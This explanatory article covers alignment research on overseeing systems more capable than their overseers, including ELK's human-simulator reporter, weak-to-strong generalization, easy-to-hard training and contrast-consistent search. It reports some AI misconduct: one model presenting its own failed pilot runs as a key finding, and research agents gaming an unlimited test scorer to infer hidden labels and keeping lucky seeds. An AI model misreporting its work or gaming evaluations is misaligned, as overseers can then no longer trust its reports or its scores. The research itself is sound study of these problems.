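# Whether alignment methods can avoid relying on a distinction between human and superhuman ability

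## Why alignment methods distinguish human-level from superhuman ability

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Part of this work is getting systems to give true answers, including answers their users can't check. Nearly every method for doing this depends at some point on an overseer, the person (or sometimes another model) whose judgement developers use to train or check the system. Researchers therefore distinguish between human-level tasks, where the available overseers can tell good work from bad, and superhuman tasks, where the system does better than the people available to judge it. They expect methods that rely on those people's judgement to fail on superhuman tasks.

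Since 2022, some researchers have argued that certain methods can work the same way on tasks within human ability and tasks beyond it. If they are right, experiments on questions people can already answer would be evidence of how these methods perform on questions nobody can answer. Otherwise, a method could pass every test people know how to set and still give false answers to the questions they most need it for.

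### Training on human judgement

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human-written text, its pre-training distribution. The resulting base model continues a passage in a likely way, whether or not the continuation is true. Developers then train it on people's judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a question and people judge which are better. A second network learns to predict those judgements, and training adjusts the model to produce answers that this network rates higher. A simpler method trains the model to reproduce labels, which are recorded answers such as "true" or "false" attached to examples.

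Either way, training rewards the overseer's verdict, and the truth has an influence only as far as the verdict follows it. How far that is depends on the question. Take three questions about medicines:

- Does the leaflet in this box list drowsiness as a side effect? Anyone who can read can check.
- Does this patient's heart trace show a prolonged QT interval, an electrical change that some drugs cause and that can be dangerous? A cardiologist can check. Most people can't.
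- Will this newly made compound damage the livers of people who take it for ten years? The question has a true answer, and nobody yet knows it.

Suppose a model knows enough medicine and chemistry to answer all three questions correctly, and let V(a) be the probability that the overseer approves answer a. Training pushes the model towards the truth on a question only if V(true answer) is greater than V(most convincing false answer). On the leaflet question, the difference is about as large as it can be, since anyone who looks will catch the error. On the heart trace, it depends on whom the developer hired as overseer. A cardiologist can tell the right reading from the wrong one, but a layperson finds both equally fluent and judges them by tone, confidence and agreement with what they already thought. If the wrong reading does better on those, training moves the model away from an answer it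 had right. The developer can avoid this on the heart trace by hiring a cardiologist, but there is no better overseer to hire for the compound question.

Jan Leike, then co-leading OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that RLHF "just won't scale", because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. He was partly worried that if AI systems did the work of millions of researchers, nobody could look at all of it, and reviewers would miss important bugs. So a capability gap (the amount by which a system is more able than its overseer at a task) can arise even where a person could have checked each piece of work given the time.

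### The direct translator and the human simulator

An obvious remedy is to train on the questions people can judge, but the honesty this teaches might not extend to the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, explains why using the example of an imaginary vault.

An AI system operates a vault and guards the diamond inside. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera so that the predicted footage looks perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have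 represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. This is latent knowledge, information that a model has and uses internally but does not necessarily put into its output. Elicitation means getting the model to report it.

Adding cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues objected that a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and that people would forever be adding equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system. They proposed instead that a developer attach a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The developer trains the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. This training could produce two very different reporters.

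The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For instance, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in coarser categories, such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and returns the matching category. The human simulator works out what a person who saw only the footage and the actions would conclude, and returns that conclusion.

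The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer on every scene that people label correctly. If every label in the training set is correct, both reporters have the same training error, so the labels provide no reason to prefer either one. Adding more correct labels doesn't change this. Mistaken labels favor the wrong reporter, because the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes and therefore fits the data better than the direct translator.

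The direct translator and the human simulator both read the medicine leaflet correctly. They also both read the heart traces correctly if cardiologists label them, but labels from laypeople would contain errors that favour a simulator of laypeople. When asked about the new compound, the direct translator reports what the model's knowledge of chemistry implies, while the human simulator reports what a well-informed person would guess, perhaps that the compound is probably safe because similar ones were. No one can write a label for this question that would distinguish the two reporters.

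Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a strategy if they found one plausible way it could fail. Their test case supposes that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities, though they did not believe that real networks are so tidy. They also found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the honest reporter, since translating what the model already represents may be the most natural way to answer. The argument shows that labels alone don't determine whether training produces the honest reporter, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Experiments could help to show how hard that is in a real network, but no one knows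 which experiments to trust.

### Burns's argument for methods without labels

Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, addressed that problem of trust in December 2022. Burns thought that much theoretical work on alignment was ungrounded or intractable, and that much experimental work would not carry over to superhuman systems. If a method made GPT-3, a language model from 2020, truthful, why should anyone believe it would do the same for a far stronger successor? Burns's answer was roughly as follows.

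1. For alignment purposes, the biggest difference between GPT-3 and the successor is that people can judge GPT-3's answers and could not judge many of the successor's.
2. A method that trains on human judgement takes this difference in as an input. As tasks outgrow the overseers, its training signal gets worse.
3. A label-free method uses no human answers to the questions at hand, so it has no such input to go bad.
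4. Nothing in a label-free method therefore makes human-level examples a special case, and its success on them may be evidence about superhuman ones.

Burns wrote that, for a label-free method, there is "not necessarily any fundamental difference" between human-level and superhuman ability, and claimed only that such methods are more likely to scale, all else equal. Working without labels also changes what a test result means. If a label-trained method sorts true statements about leaflets from false ones, the labels people gave it can explain its success. A label-free method that does the same has found something in the model that matches the truth without being told which statements are true. Burns and colleagues had just published one such method, contrast-consistent search, which looks in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) for a feature that takes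 opposite values on a statement and its negation.

The distinction also had a practical motive. When a system trained on human feedback knows more than its overseers, its developer can either limit it to claims that people can assess, which loses much of its value, or let it make other claims too, in which case training rewards some false ones.

Burns was careful about what should count as label-free. Reading a base model's ordinary output requires no collected labels, but that output is a prediction of what people would write, and people are often wrong. A method that relied on it would still depend on human judgement. Burns also conceded that current models might represent only what a person would call true, while a superhuman model might also represent what it has worked out itself. An experiment on a current model could then succeed by finding what a person would call true, when researchers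 will want the superhuman model's own conclusions. Burns had several hypotheses about why this problem might be manageable, but they all concerned models that did not yet exist.

### The reply about human-written text

Paul Christiano, first author of the ARC report, replied to Burns and mostly agreed. He particularly liked the idea of studying methods for which the line between human-level and superhuman ability is unimportant. One of his main reservations was that the line can still matter for language models, because their pre-training distribution is at human level.

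A network that learns by predicting human text is likely to represent what people would say, which is what the human simulator computes. In most of that text, what people say about leaflets is also true, so a label-free method that searches the network for something truth-like could find what people would say instead of what is true. The method would then depend on human ability through the text the network learned from, however carefully the training signal was chosen. This is why Christiano was curious whether such methods would work on networks that play Go and have never learned from human sentences.

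Christiano also doubted that dropping labels helps as much as Burns suggested. In Christiano's view, the core question is how simply a model represents truth. A method that uses labels and favours simple solutions should also find a simple representation, while a complicated one would be a problem for label-free methods too. Adding any available labels could only make a method more likely to work. The benefit of leaving them out comes during validation, when researchers decide whether to believe a result, because a method that performs well only with labels has probably overfitted to them.

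Burns largely accepted the point about validation. He and Christiano still disagreed about whether researchers could find enough conditions, such as consistency under negation, to single out the truth with little human oversight. Burns was optimistic, while Christiano thought the answer depended on quantities nobody had yet measured well and read the early results more cautiously. Burns's case about what a test on today's questions can show still holds in a weaker form. Success without labels is better evidence than success with labels, but how much better depends on what the model learned from.

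### Two claims, and four places where the distinction can enter

Burns's argument puts two separate claims close together. The first is that a method does not use the distinction between human-level and superhuman tasks, which anyone can check by reading the method's steps and looking for a human answer among the inputs. The second is that the method's results on human-level tasks carry over to superhuman ones, which only evidence can settle.

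The procedural claim can hold while the transfer claim fails. Suppose a label-free method runs the same arithmetic on the leaflet question and the compound question. On the leaflet question, the truth matches what a person would conclude, so the method scores well whichever of the two it has found. On the compound question they may differ. If they do, and the method has found the human conclusion, its answer is worthless. Conversely, a developer might train a reporter only on human labels and, by luck, get the direct translator. That method uses the distinction but still transfers across it.

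The distinction can get into a method in four places.

- The training signal. If people's verdicts or labels shape the model, or shape the tool that reads the model, the signal is only as good as those people are at the task.
- The choice among truth-like features. A truth-like feature is anything a model represents that behaves logically like truth, holding of a statement when it fails of the negation. What is true is one such feature and what a typical person would call true is another. A method that finds several needs some way to pick, and the way it picks may work only where people know the answer.
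- The training data. Text written by people carries their knowledge and their errors into the model before anyone applies an alignment method at all.
- Validation. Researchers who want to know whether a method works need questions with known answers, and the answers they have are mostly ones that people could supply. Burns named the lack of good evaluation set-ups as the bottleneck in testing for superhuman knowledge.

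Dropping human labels addresses problems with the training signal but not with the text the model learned from. A label-free method might still identify the wrong truth-like feature, and someone still has to score the method's results. Evidence for transfer has to rule out each of these problems separately.

### A line that runs between tasks

The terms "human-level model" and "superhuman model" are shorthand and can mislead. Speaking to Filan in 2023, Leike observed that an AI system's skill profile differs from a person's. Language models, he said, were already vastly better than people at translation and at knowing facts, but significantly worse at arithmetic. Filan added that they were worse at arithmetic at least if the person could use pen and paper. The line between human-level and superhuman ability therefore depends on the tools available to the overseer as well as on the model.

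The contrasts had become much starker by November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several checking programs confirmed it within a day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude made technical advances on this task that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the result.

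The results were different for ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own working week, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. One failure was a convincing false answer. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models under test too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's researchers caught the error because they know how such experiments go wrong, but a less experienced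 overseer might well have approved the finding.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The comparison with the Riemann proof is slightly imperfect, since Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and Epoch hired no mathematicians to set its tasks. But ability is also uneven within single models. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a system that matches human experts at some demanding work but falls well behind people in parts of many other tasks, in ways that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. The boundary also moves. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

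So a single reply can fall on both sides of the line between human-level and superhuman ability. When asked about a patient's medicines, a model might quote the leaflet as well as anyone, misread a heart trace that a cardiologist would get right, and predict a new compound's effect on the liver better than any toxicologist. An overseer could reliably check the quotation and, with the right training, the reading of the trace, but could not judge the prediction.

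This differs from the situation in 2022, when Burns was arguing about a future superhuman model and any evidence had to generalize from an existing network to one that nobody had built. Researchers can now develop a method on questions that people can settle, then apply it to the same network on questions that they can't, though they still need some way to score the answers.

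## Methods built on the gap: weak supervisors and easy examples

In 2022 Burns hoped to find methods for which the capability gap does not matter. Other methods assume the gap exists, and researchers test them by creating a smaller version of it on tasks whose answers people already know. Some experiments replace the human overseer with a less able model. Others keep reliable human labels but supply them only for easy questions.

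### A small model in place of the human overseer

By December 2023 Burns was at OpenAI. People could not yet test how well they would train a broadly superhuman model, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a small model on correct labels for one part of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor, an overseer less able than the model it will train.
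2. Have the weak supervisor label another part of the dataset, mistakes included.
3. Train a large base model, the student, on those flawed labels.
4. Train a second copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

Like the reporter in ARC's vault, the student could learn the task itself or learn to predict its supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped it would learn the task, reasoning that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the student anything new. The labels only have to indicate which of the things the student already represents is the one people want.

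They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a supervisor at 78%, a student at 79.5% and a ceiling at 80% also give 0.75. Because finding the ceiling requires training the student on correct labels, nobody can calculate PGR for a question like the one about the new compound.

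The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | More than 20% even across very wide gaps, and often more than 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the training objective |
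| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra next-word training on the replies, worth some 10 to 20 points |

The weakest result, on predicting people's preferences between replies, bears most directly on alignment because RLHF depends on those predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. In chess, training on labels from very weak supervisors left some students performing worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

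### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

Plain training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues saw the student learn the task and then start learning its supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping when the student's answers were most often correct would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Choosing that stopping point requires the correct answers, so the result helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a usable method.

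Their remedy was to mix the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion. For each example, the training target becomes

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true, while the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This is close to the student's own 0.9, whereas training on the weak label alone would have pulled the student down towards 0.3. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, using the mixed target raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than training on the weak labels alone.

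The confidence term brings the method closer to what Burns had argued for in 2022, because three quarters of the target now comes from the student rather than an overseer. The term also depends on outside knowledge of the share of labels that are true. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as true, which was right for the datasets they had balanced. Balancing made little difference for most datasets but mattered a good deal for a few.

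Theory suggests that the supervisor still limits the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error and traces the main limitations to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor must generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Training the student for too long makes it fit the supervisor's errors.

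### How a small model differs from a person

Burns and colleagues identified two ways their stand-in might make the problem look easier than it is. Both arise because the models learned from text written at a human level.

In weak-to-strong experiments, larger student models agreed with their supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement. Large models apparently have difficulty reproducing a small model's mistakes. Human mistakes may be easier to imitate, because pre-training teaches language models to predict what people write, including their errors. A superhuman model with human overseers might therefore easily become a human simulator.

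Burns and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the student can predict the supervisor's errors. Using a dataset of science questions, they built supervisors whose verdicts the student could reproduce exactly, and the student barely improved on them. When the labels contained the same number of errors placed at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. They then made imitation trivial for the full models by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's verdict. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The outcome therefore depends on how predictable the overseer's errors are to the student as well as on how accurate the overseer is, and human errors may be among the most predictable.

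The other difference is leakage through pre-training. Simple science questions much like those in the test sets were very likely in the models' training text, along with people's answers, so the weak labels only had to elicit what the student had already learned from human examples. A model trained on cardiology textbooks is in the same position with heart traces. But nobody has written down the answer for the new compound, so whatever the model can work out about it was never in its training text. Burns and colleagues thought such knowledge might be harder to elicit.

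They checked this in image recognition, using a student network, DINO, that had been pre-trained on pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. A probe trained on the larger student's activations using AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so PGR was about 0.42. That is decent evidence that weak labels can elicit an ability that was never demonstrated in a network's pre-training. But the experiment stayed within human ability, because people had chosen the categories and could check every picture.

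Burns and colleagues suggested repeating their experiments with schoolchildren aged about eight supervising the strongest models. Children's errors are human errors, so this would address the imitation problem, but not the leakage.

### Reliable labels on easy questions

A weak supervisor labels every question, often wrongly. In easy-to-hard generalization, the overseer labels only the questions that people can settle, and the developer hopes the model will behave the same way on the rest. With the medical questions, people would label the leaflets but not the compound.

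Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured hardness in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the thinking skill required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how hard the question was for other models. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but models did worse on the harder questions whichever measure was used.

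The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, and showed it at most ten solved examples before each test question. The test questions were always hard. Hase and colleagues varied only the examples, and calculated a supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy examples − no examples) / (hard examples − no examples)

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples gave most or all of the improvement that hard ones did. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's much lower PGR figures, because the baseline here is the same large model without examples, whereas Burns and colleagues used a small, less able model.

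Hase and colleagues took the result to mean that a few easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, without teaching it new skills. They also found that if people mislabel 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, training on the easy questions can produce better answers to hard questions than training on the hard ones.

The effect weakened as the distance grew. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples (about age 13) recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The limit was sharper in chess. When Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles with low difficulty ratings, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, the training made no difference or made the models slightly worse. Chess probably differs because models can often answer college science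 questions using facts they have read, but must work out a hard puzzle from the position.

A method can avoid this problem if judging a solution is easier than finding one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) divided competition mathematics problems by official difficulty level, calling levels 1 to 3 easy and 4 and 5 hard. They trained an evaluator on the easy problems to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. The evaluator then scored attempts at problems of every level, including hard ones whose answers were not in the training data. In one use, a solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and the evaluator's scores weighted a vote among the final answers. With up to 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver got 52.5% of the 500 test problems right. Weighted voting helped most on the hard problems.

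In the other use, the evaluator's scores serve as the reward for further training of the solver. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.0% overall, ahead of the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. But most of the improvement came on the easy problems. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. On a second dataset, accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. The evaluator's judgement clearly carried over to hard problems to some extent, but using it as a training signal helped little there, where improvement was most needed. Sun and colleagues also chose the best version of each trained model by its accuracy on a validation set drawn from all five levels, so correct answers to hard problems had some influence.

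All of this work uses the difference between easy and hard questions as a proxy for the difference between human and superhuman ability. Questions count as hard if they are set for older students or have a higher difficulty rating, but people have answered all of them, and a person can get from third grade to college in about ten years. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which no amount of human effort produces a reliable label. They also could not rule out that the models had memorized some hard answers from their training text. Later researchers have built stress tests for easy-to-hard methods, but the original studies show only that these methods can bridge the gap between two levels of human ability.

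### Asking less of the overseer

Labelling requires the overseer to give a verdict, as does debate, where models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Work in 2026 has tried to make the overseer's task easier by asking only for comments. A person who can't tell whether a proof is right may still notice that it ignores one of the conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it.

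On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weak model alone solved 40.0% at the first attempt and the strong model alone solved 71.7%. With the weak model's criticism, the strong model solved 75.0%, or two more problems. Its first-attempt accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. Its score for following detailed instructions rose much more, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

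It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the critic, because Jin and colleagues did not test revision without any criticism. To test bad criticism, they looked for one comment per instruction that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and reused it on all 16 attempts. At least one attempt then succeeded on 88.0% of the instructions, compared with 77.8% for 16 unrevised answers and 90.8% with the ordinary comments. So a good part of the gain on this task may come from having a second try.

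They then trained the strong model to work without the critic. At each word, training moved the model's predictions towards those it made when it could see the criticism. Average accuracy on the instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

This training still depends on known answers. Jin and colleagues kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Checking correctness takes an answer key or a program, which supplies the labels in place of the weak critic. Without that filter, the method would have to rely on comments that are sometimes misleading.

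Evaluation-conditioned training gives the model information about how bad the overseer is, without improving the overseer. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), each training example includes a description of the feedback behind it. When people use the model, they describe to it a better overseer than any in the training data and hope that it extrapolates.

One experiment used sums of one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer and the model had to say whether it was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing. The value of s represented how easily the overseer was swayed. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and the prompt stated its value. At test time, the prompt described an overseer with s = 0. Models trained this way endorsed wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9%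 for models trained on the same rewards without descriptions of the overseer. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed. Whenever s was below 1, honesty earned a higher reward than agreement, so the training data already included overseers who rewarded the truth.

The other experiment trained a model on articles with a political slant, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training data had no labels. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%. Harris and colleagues reply, fairly, that the original never saw biased data and that they were asking whether a model can recover from it. Still, the labels made up less than half of the drop from the original score.

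The method assumes that the developer can describe the faults in the feedback correctly. When Harris and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, the benefit disappeared. Developers may be able to describe a bias that people know they have. But overseers who can't judge a compound's effect on the liver often won't know in which direction they are wrong. And a model told to satisfy a perfect toxicologist might simulate the toxicologist people imagine instead of reporting its own best prediction.

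### AI agents as weak-to-strong researchers

The highest PGR reported so far in this line of work came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

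One of their best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies mostly on the student for guidance. It applies contrast-consistent search, Burns's label-free method from 2022, to find a direction in the student's activations that behaves like truth. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method decides by a majority vote of the weak labels. It also uses those labels in a brief round of ordinary training, which gives more weight to examples where the weak label and the activations agree. A final stage uses no labels and rewards the student for giving confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places.

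The agents could not see the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some learned to change one answer at a time and infer the correct label from the change in score. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and they acknowledged that unlimited scoring had effectively turned the test set into a tuning set. They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one also worked on code. When Wen and colleagues tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's preferences.

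Agents have since been applied to other alignment problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that reduced ten faults for which people already had benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Wen and colleagues expect designing such benchmarks to become the bottleneck in alignment research, now that agents can propose ideas and run the experiments.

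## Finding truth in a model's activations without labels

One of the best methods the AI agents devised took its central step from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns had worked on before joining OpenAI. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) as a way to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's activations, without using people's answers or the model's output. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and the researchers reasoned that few other features in a model are likely to follow this pattern.

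### How the search works

The method has four steps.

1. Write each question out twice, once answered yes and once answered no. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x+ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and x− ("Are cats mammals? No"). This is a contrast pair. Exactly one of the two is true, and nobody has to know which.
2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Normalize the yes versions and the no versions separately, by subtracting each group's average activations from every member of that group. The two versions of a question differ in their last word and in their truth. Subtracting the averages removes most of what the words "Yes" and "No" contribute and leaves what varies from one question to the next.
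4. Fit a probe p. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the version is true.

Fitting the probe means choosing weights that make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes a probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Always giving 0.5 results in a loss of 0.25.

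Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the yes version of the cat question and 0.2 to the no version. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. To get an answer, the method averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), here 0.9 and 0.8, which gives 0.85 and counts as a yes.

If we swap the two numbers, so that the yes version gets 0.2 and the no version 0.9, the first term is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, the second is still 0.04, and the loss is still 0.05. But the average is now 0.15, so the answer is that cats are not mammals. A probe that gets every question right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong.

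### The 2022 results and the labels that remained

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including ones on film reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model a question without giving examples and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for a version of prompting adjusted to give each answer equally often. These averages exclude T0, a model whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. An ordinary probe trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%, so CCS's improvement over prompting was about a quarter of the labelled probe's.

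CCS had its largest advantage over prompting when something had made the model's output less accurate. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This cut one model's accuracy under prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is consistent with CCS detecting something other than what the model is about to output. But the evidence is modest, because the absurd answers had little effect on most of the other models, and correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

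Burns and colleagues still used labels at two points. One was in choosing each probe's direction. The loss is the same for a probe and its reverse, so they scored each probe both ways round against the test labels and kept the better score. This takes only one bit of information, but it means that no probe can score below 50%.

Burns and colleagues described a way to identify which group is true without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" into opposite groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and whichever group that statement lands in is the false group. They did not put this into practice, and it works only if the model also represents the truth of joined statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) derives a truth axis in small language models from the differences between paired true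 and false statements. Without labels, its method, like CCS, identifies the axis but not which end is true.

Burns and colleagues also relied on labels when choosing questions, because they balanced their datasets so that the two answers were correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that unbalanced training data can impair their method, and points out that the method isn't truly unsupervised if it depends on this balance.

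One possible reason is the normalization step. If the right answer to every question were yes, all the yes versions would be true, and subtracting their average would remove the effect of truth along with the effect of the word "Yes". In the simplest case, where truth adds a fixed amount to the activations, the share of truth-related variation that remains after normalization is 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of questions whose answer is yes. All of it remains at q = 0.5, but only 36% at q = 0.9. Nobody knows q for a set of questions like the one about the new compound. A developer could restore the balance by turning a random half of the questions into their opposites ("Is the compound harmless to the liver?"), but that would add a conspicuous difference in wording, and such differences cause problems for the method.

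### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" proves that for any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe p has the lowest possible loss and gives exactly the answers in h. For example, h might assign 1 to questions with an even number of letters and 0 to the rest. The short proof sets p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, where x+ and x− are the question paired with the answers "yes" and "no".

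- The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is 0. The smaller of the two is therefore 0, and so is the second term.
- The method's answer is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). Both equal h, so the answer is h.

The loss can't fall below 0, so a probe that counts letters does as well as a probe that knows the truth.

A trained probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. Given any probe and any rule h, we can replace each of the probe's two probabilities with 1 minus that probability wherever its answer disagrees with h. The altered probe follows h on every question and has the same loss as the original probe. Farquhar and colleagues proved this for a slightly corrected loss, because the original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. With the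 original loss, swapping the two probabilities on the questions where the probe disagrees with h, as in the cat example, gives the same result.

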